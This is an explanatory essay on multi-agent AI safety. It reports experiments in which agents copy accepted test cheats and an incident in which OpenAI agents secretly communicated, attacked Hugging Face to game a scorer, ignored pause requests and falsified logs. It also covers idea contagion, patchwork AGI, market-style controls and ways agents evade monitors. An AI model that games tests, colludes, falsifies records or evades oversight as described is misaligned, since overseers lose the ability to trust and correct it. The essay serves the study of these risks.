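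Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Vaid told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, but to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, in which an automatic check labelled any code that passed the tests "accepted". Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

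That comparison could mislead if some problems were easier to cheat on, because teams with those problems would both see more cheats and cheat more. So Vaid also planted the same cheat in some records but not others. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the main model in the study, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

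GPT-5.6-luna's cheating rate was already 44% without a cheat in the record, because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents seem to have read this as permission. A teammate's cheat also showed them how to do it, which may be why rejecting it didn't help more. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

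Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when nobody posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. But on the other problem Vaid gave these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread.

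Seeing a cheat accepted made agents more likely to cheat again, but most of this effect disappeared when an agent lost its context, because its weights hadn't changed. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

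### Coordination that nobody planned

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents began cheating together without anyone arranging it.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult test of hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer.

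The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and many of the recipients passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no agent of similar ability would have reached alone.

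OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had misunderstood the scoring and that the attack did not improve their results. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

One agent hesitated because the work would harm a real company, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents from submissive ones, which follow any instruction. An agent that takes orders from its peers may obey its owner in a test and still be easy for a group to redirect.

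The UK AI Security Institute announced a smaller case in August. During a security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by pressuring its maintainer. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that instances in separate test runs also coordinated through public websites and used accounts that other instances had created.

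Neither incident clearly shows safe agents forming an unsafe group. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Many had impossible tasks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents may have started misbehaving before they found the board, rather than because of it.

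There is also evidence that the agents influenced each other. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, over 90% joined quickly, and some gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. Vaid's experiments show that seeing others cheat can have this effect, but no one has rerun the incident with the same agents but without the board. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. This is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with a model that hadn't had this training.

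The evidence is also limited, because Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more transcripts than they could read. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their warning that the AI agents they used had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

### A warning in advance

Some kinds of spread are easy to contain. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to create ideas that would pass from agent to agent. They had a language model write messages promoting a cause, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy over humans, and repeatedly improve them, keeping the versions that spread best. They then gave a message to one member of a six-agent programming team and checked whether the others wrote the cause into their own memory files.

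The idea of whale welfare spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those running Gemini 3 Flash. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in each agent's instructions protected it almost completely against these ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk to be "real but currently limited".

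An idea can also die out or change as agents pass it on. If an agent has a probability p of converting each agent it meets, the idea keeps spreading only when agents meet more than 1/p others on average. At 16%, each agent would have to meet at least seven others. Limiting how many others an agent can contact may therefore stop an idea from spreading, even if some agents are susceptible to it. In longer chains, agents reworded the message until little of the original was left. For example, one call for AI rights became a general suggestion to treat other minds with respect.

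In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked less well once a cheat was labelled as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that beliefs were harder to remove from a group than to keep out. Warnings are therefore better placed in the agents' initial instructions than posted after the group has accepted a mistake.

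These results may not carry over to agents like OpenAI's. Adopting a strange cause doesn't help an agent do its task, but OpenAI's agents were sharing what they thought was a way to pass a test. A warning against strange ideas might not keep them from adopting an idea that looks useful.

### Testing the group as a group

Developers need to test agents in the same arrangement they will work in, with the same shared records and ways of communicating. One sentence about acceptance changed how often Vaid's agents cheated, so a test that omits such details could easily miss the problem. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting agents see each other's graded work during safety tests.

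The number of agents also matters, because behaviour that is very rare in individual agents can be almost certain to occur in a large group. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board. A developer who tests 1,000 agents separately has about a 90% chance of never seeing this happen. In a run of 30,000 agents, there is a 95% chance that at least one starts a board, and the others then only have to find it.

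Monitoring has to cover the whole group too. Anderson describes a 2025 spying campaign in which hackers split the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude subagents. A monitor that checks each agent's record separately may detect nothing wrong. Anderson also recommends a monitor from a different model family, because one that shares the agents' weights might fail in the same situations. As of August 2026, Anderson knew of very few multi-agent tests in the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

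Someone also has to act on what a monitor finds. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board. They cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents soon built another.

### Who answers for the result?

OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it was clear which company was responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties supply parts of a group. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user may all have a claim on what it does, and that deciding whose interests come first isn't purely technical.

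In the haulage example, the sales agent's developer could show that the agent had stopped on command, and the assistant's developer could show that no order to stop had reached the assistant. The fault was in the rule that let the scheduler reassign a task after a manager had stopped it. Whoever set up the shared task list chose that rule and could have changed it, so it makes sense to hold them responsible. The same reasoning applies to whoever decides which agents can communicate and what counts as accepted work, since those choices affected how the groups behaved in Shen's and Vaid's experiments.

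A group can form without anyone setting it up, as when one household's agent recruits agents from other developers. Investigators would then need a record of which agent assigned each task to which other agent. The agents can't be the only ones keeping this record, because they could falsify it. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked.

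## Would many specialised agents be safer than one general AI?

A group of agents can do harm that none of its members would do alone, but a single AI with all the group's abilities isn't obviously safer. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, has argued that the world could have the benefits of superintelligence without building such an AI.

### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and computing power. Together, the services could eventually do everything a general AI could do, including developing new services.

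Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. An excellent AI translator would need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, because people write about all of them, but its job would still be to take in one text and produce another. It would have no reason to make plans for the world or keep itself running, so it could have vast knowledge without far-reaching goals.

Drexler also expects efficiency to keep services narrow. Abilities use computing power, so developers who want a cheap, accurate translator will leave out whatever doesn't help it translate. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where no single vehicle can both set a land speed record and carry a busload of passengers.

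In Drexler's account, AI improves through research and development, whereas older accounts of superintelligence often described an AI that rewrites itself. Some services design new systems and others train or test them. The finished products don't change until somebody replaces them, so people can test each part before relying on it.

Drexler argues that a system made of rational agents need not act like a single agent, contrary to a common assumption. One service can propose plans while another looks for flaws in them, so the whole system needn't pursue a single goal. A user can also consult the critic directly, which isn't possible when one AI does both jobs.

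Services could still be dangerous, and Drexler doesn't claim otherwise. Criminals could use them, and a combination of services might start to behave like an agent. Anyone with good enough services could also use them to build a dangerous general AI. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the report, Drexler expects somebody to do this eventually and hopes that people will by then have superintelligent services to help defend them. The defenders would need a head start, but an attacker might be able to buy the same services on the same day.

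### Would people settle for services?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had already doubted that specialised software could replace general AI. He argued that a modern economy has so many different tasks that writing a separate program for each would take far too long.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against relying on AIs that only give information. A navigation app can plan a route better than any person, but it doesn't drive the car or control the traffic lights. An AI that did those things would be more useful because it wouldn't have to wait for a person to act on each answer. Gwern adds that an AI that can act also learns better, since it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

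*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that AI companies are already building agents because their users want them. It also argues that developers can't simply choose to make docile tools, because AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective.

These are strong objections to AIs that only advise, but Drexler's services can include agents. "Deliver this load to Leeds by Friday" is a job for an agent, and it still has a clear end point. "Make this company as much money as possible" has no end point and could involve almost anything, and plenty of owners would pay for an AI that could do it.

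Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler, describes in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) how a company's separate AI services might gradually become one system that makes decisions and acts on them. This could happen once the chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or on another AI's way of carrying it out, so the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The combined system might have the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

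Even if every service stays narrow, something has to combine them. An overseer that can handle any new job needs broad knowledge, skill at planning and enough time to see long projects through. The services were supposed to lack these properties. Drexler could divide the overseer into smaller services too, but Ngo doubts that the result could compete with a system trained as a whole. Some work doesn't divide easily. While writing the post, Ngo had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and it is hard to see which part of that a separate service could have done.

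Ngo therefore thinks Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a single agent. Ngo accepts that a system of services would be less likely to cause a catastrophe, but expects unified agents to overtake it eventually because they would be more efficient.

Since 2019, general models have done much better than Drexler expected. The same model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems, so developers haven't needed a separate system for each task. However, companies use these models much as Drexler described, by giving each instance a limited job.

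Limiting an AI's assignment protects people much less than limiting its abilities. Drexler's ideal translator couldn't plan a cyberattack because it would never have learned how, whereas a general model told to translate still has all its other abilities. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had a limited assignment, a test of hacking skills, and went far beyond it. Drexler's argument for safety is strongest for systems trained for one task, and gives little reassurance about a general model with a narrow prompt.

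### Cheaper specialists

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay from around June 2025, Drexler admits having had no idea how strong and general language models would become. Drexler still expects specialists to do most of the work, partly because large models are expensive to train.

The computing needed for training grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so if N is the number of weights,

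training cost ∝ N²

A model with 50 billion weights therefore costs about a hundredth as much to train as one with 500 billion. For the price of the large model, a developer could train 100 of the smaller ones, which would have 5 trillion weights between them, ten times as many as the large model.

The gain is smaller if the specialists all have to learn many of the same things. Suppose each uses 40 billion of its 50 billion weights for language and general knowledge. If we count that shared part only once, the 100 models have 40 + 100 × 10 = 1,040 billion weights in total, which is about twice as many as the large model has, rather than ten times as many.

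Somebody also has to choose the specialities, collect the training data and check the results, and experts in a field such as cardiology seldom know how to train a model. Drexler expects AI assistants to make this work much easier. The essay's example of a specialised system is Stanford's Biomni, in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. General models would remain in such systems as orchestrators, which Drexler describes as generality itself becoming a speciality.

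Splitting a system into separate models would give people more places to intervene. People could watch the messages between models, restrict which specialists work together, or keep certain knowledge out of the training of the orchestrator, the model that coordinates the specialists. But Drexler warns that an orchestrator with few abilities of its own could still direct enormous resources. Small models might also be dangerous in combination, and governments that watch only the largest training projects could easily miss them.

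### How a patchwork could become general

A system like this could arise without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that companies could build cheap agents for particular jobs and connect them until the network could do any task that people routinely do. An AI with that range is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In a *patchwork AGI*, only the network as a whole has this general ability.

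Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Suppose one of the haulage companies wants to know whether its rival is short of money. Agent B can search for the rival's accounts but can't extract figures from them. Agent C can extract the figures but needs another agent to find the accounts, and agent D can run the calculations if it is given the figures. Agent A can only assign work and write up the results.

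None of the four agents can produce the report alone. If each does its step correctly 95% of the time, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Without checks along the way, longer chains are less reliable, and a chain of 20 steps would succeed only 36% of the time.

A network could gain abilities slowly as developers add agents, or very quickly if it gets a better orchestrator. Suppose a typical job has ten steps, and each step succeeds whenever the orchestrator chooses the right agent. An orchestrator that chooses correctly 80% of the time would complete 11% of jobs, while one that chooses correctly 99% of the time would complete 90%. The specialists are the same in both cases, so testing each one separately would not reveal the change.

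The network may not need an orchestrator, because agents could find each other through directories and buy the skills they lack. People could supply some of these skills. If the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow expert tasks or physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

This makes it hard to say when a patchwork AGI has arrived. Tomašev and colleagues propose testing whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities. Nobody could test every combination, since even 30 agents can form more than a billion groups. Observers would have to watch the groups that do form. They could track the hardest tasks these groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also look for a stable, closely connected core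 of agents, though agents that copy or delete themselves would make the core harder to follow.

Progress in single models has made it less likely that the first AGI will be a patchwork, because a network adds less when one model can do more. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours, meaning that they succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. But the argument about cost still holds, because a company won't pay for the best available model to sort invoices if a small one does it well enough.

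### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping networks of agents inside a controlled market. Their plan has four layers: the market's own rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation. They acknowledge that many of the measures are undeveloped, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on related problems.

The market would charge agents for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes every other agent's searches worse, so it would pay a high fee. A tiny charge for each request could also discourage spam. At a tenth of a cent each, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's crowded-queue experiment would have cost the agents $2,400, or about $20 for each accepted request.

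Charges work only if agents respond to them, and the evidence that they do is poor. In the simulated town in Nepal, business owners hardly changed their prices when 12 times as many tourists arrived. In *Worse Together*, agents that shared a token budget often failed to decide which jobs to leave out. Training might fix this, but safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents could lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for agents with safety certificates.

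Each agent would also have an unforgeable identity tied to its legal owner, and any agents it created would be tied to the same owner. This would help investigators trace agents that no longer exist, like some in the household the FBI visited. It wouldn't necessarily stop agents from sharing accounts the way instances of Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

An agent with a bad record would lose access to the market, and agents would have to put down a deposit before doing risky work. Suppose an agent can gain g by cheating. If an overseer catches it, which happens with probability q, it gains nothing and loses its deposit, B. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as

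B > g(1 − q)/q

A deposit makes detection more effective but can't replace it. If the gain from cheating is $1,000 and the overseer catches 90% of cheats, a deposit of $112 is enough. If the overseer catches only 20%, the deposit has to be more than $4,000.

The evidence for limiting connections is more direct. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing the market into sections, so that an agent that runs code could reach one that holds private data only through a monitored gateway. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop the agents if activity rose suddenly. In Vaid's networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than the rest, which suggests that barriers could slow the spread of bad behaviour. But barriers are hard to maintain, as OpenAI found when agents it meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. The market is also useful only if it can affect the outside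 world, and any channel that lets useful work out could let out something harmful.

Finally, people and AI monitors would watch the network for signs of price-fixing, hoarding of computing power or sudden jumps in ability. They could stop a task along with every part of it that agents had passed on to others, which would have solved the haulage company's problem with the discount emails. All actions would go into a log that nobody could alter later, but an agent could still make a false entry, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Agents might also learn to stay just below any fixed alarm level, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the levels secret and changing them.

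They argue that a network could be easier to govern than a single AI, because regulators can see what agents send each other more easily than what happens inside an agent. This is true as long as agents write to each other in ordinary language. Drexler expects models to start exchanging their internal signals directly, which would remove most of the advantage unless people found a way to read those signals.

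The plan also needs a central register of agents and somebody with the power to halt the market. Whoever took control of these could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger, including that a patchwork AGI might itself take control. They call for ways of keeping the overseers accountable but don't offer a detailed solution.

### Three ways for a group to fail

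*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it, as when two lorries from one company both turn back for the same forgotten pallet. In conflict, agents have different goals and do avoidable damage, like the three agents that sabotaged each other's programs. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or check each other, as Anthropic's sellers did when they fixed prices.

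Using one general AI instead of many specialised agents wouldn't necessarily prevent conflict or the harm collusion causes. A large AI system runs as many instances, and even agents with the same model and the same job can get in each other's way, as they did while building Anthropic's fantasy game. Customers wouldn't be better off if one AI ran every shop either, because it could charge monopoly prices without colluding with anyone.

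The strongest argument against having many AIs may be that they can cause a disaster even if none of them is at fault. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch imagines companies that automate one job after another, including management, because those that don't go out of business. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and become too fast and complicated for people to judge whether they still benefit anyone. Eventually they use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Stopping one company would achieve little, because another would take over its business.

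AI agents can leave all their owners worse off even if each agent serves its owner faithfully. Suppose ten companies share a river, and each can save $10 by polluting it. Each company's pollution costs all ten companies $3 each, including the polluter. A company's agent therefore recommends polluting, for a net gain of $7. When all ten pollute, each saves $10 but loses $30, so every company is $20 worse off.

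A $27 tax on each polluter, equal to what it costs the other nine companies, would stop this. The owners' AIs could presumably warn them early enough to ask for the tax. But someone with authority over all ten companies has to collect it, and a company might move to a country that doesn't have it. A world of many AIs would therefore still need some shared authority, even if it didn't need a singleton.

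Responsibility is usually clearer with one AI, because a single developer or owner has to answer for what it does. Having only one AI would also end the race between developers, but until it was built, the chance to own the only powerful AI would give every competitor a reason to hurry, unless they agreed to build it together.

### One dangerous AI in ten

A common argument for having many AIs is that there would be no single point of failure. Suppose each newly trained model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous flaw that its developer's tests miss. The table compares one AI with ten.

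| Arrangement | Chance that at least one is dangerous | Chance that most are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 5% | 5% |
| Ten AIs with independent flaws | 40% | About 0.0003% |
| Ten copies of one AI | 5% | 5% |

Which arrangement is safest depends on how much harm one dangerous AI can do. If nine AIs can contain a dangerous tenth, ten independent AIs are much safer than one, because it is extremely unlikely that most of them will be dangerous. But if a single AI could cause a catastrophe before the others could react, the ten would be eight times as risky as one. The answer could easily differ between threats: nine safe AIs might repair the damage from a financial fraud, but would find it much harder to stop a pandemic that the tenth had started.

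Real AIs would fall between the last two rows of the table. Developers use similar methods and much of the same training text, so even models from different companies tend to share some mistakes.

### Do many agents from one developer divide power?

Ten copies of one model give no protection against a flaw they all share. They may also collude against the people supervising them more easily than varied agents would. Drexler's 2019 report lists conditions that make collusion easier: the agents are few and similar, they can see each other's actions over many rounds, and their plan can succeed even if some of them defect.

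Having many agents seems to offer little protection by itself. The group that formed around the Hugging Face attack was large, but the other conditions favoured collusion. All the agents came from one developer, they could read each other's messages, and the attack didn't need every agent to take part.

A developer could follow Drexler's advice and train several different models, give them different information, and reward some for exposing the others' mistakes. The models' errors would probably become more varied. But the developer, or an employee or thief who gained control of the company's systems, could still retrain all the models, change their instructions or switch them off. So the agents couldn't restrain the developer, even though they could check each other's work.

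Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect. If ten governments each ran their own copy, no developer could switch them all off, and each government could refuse the others' demands. Control would be divided, but every government would still be exposed to any hidden flaw in the model.

Both kinds of protection require different models whose owners can run them without each other's permission. Tomašev and colleagues would also limit how much computing power any one owner, orchestrator or group of agents could accumulate, since a dominant group could use its resources to resist correction. The two haulage companies have very little of this protection while they rent the same model, because the developer can withdraw it. Adding many more agents from the same developer wouldn't change that.
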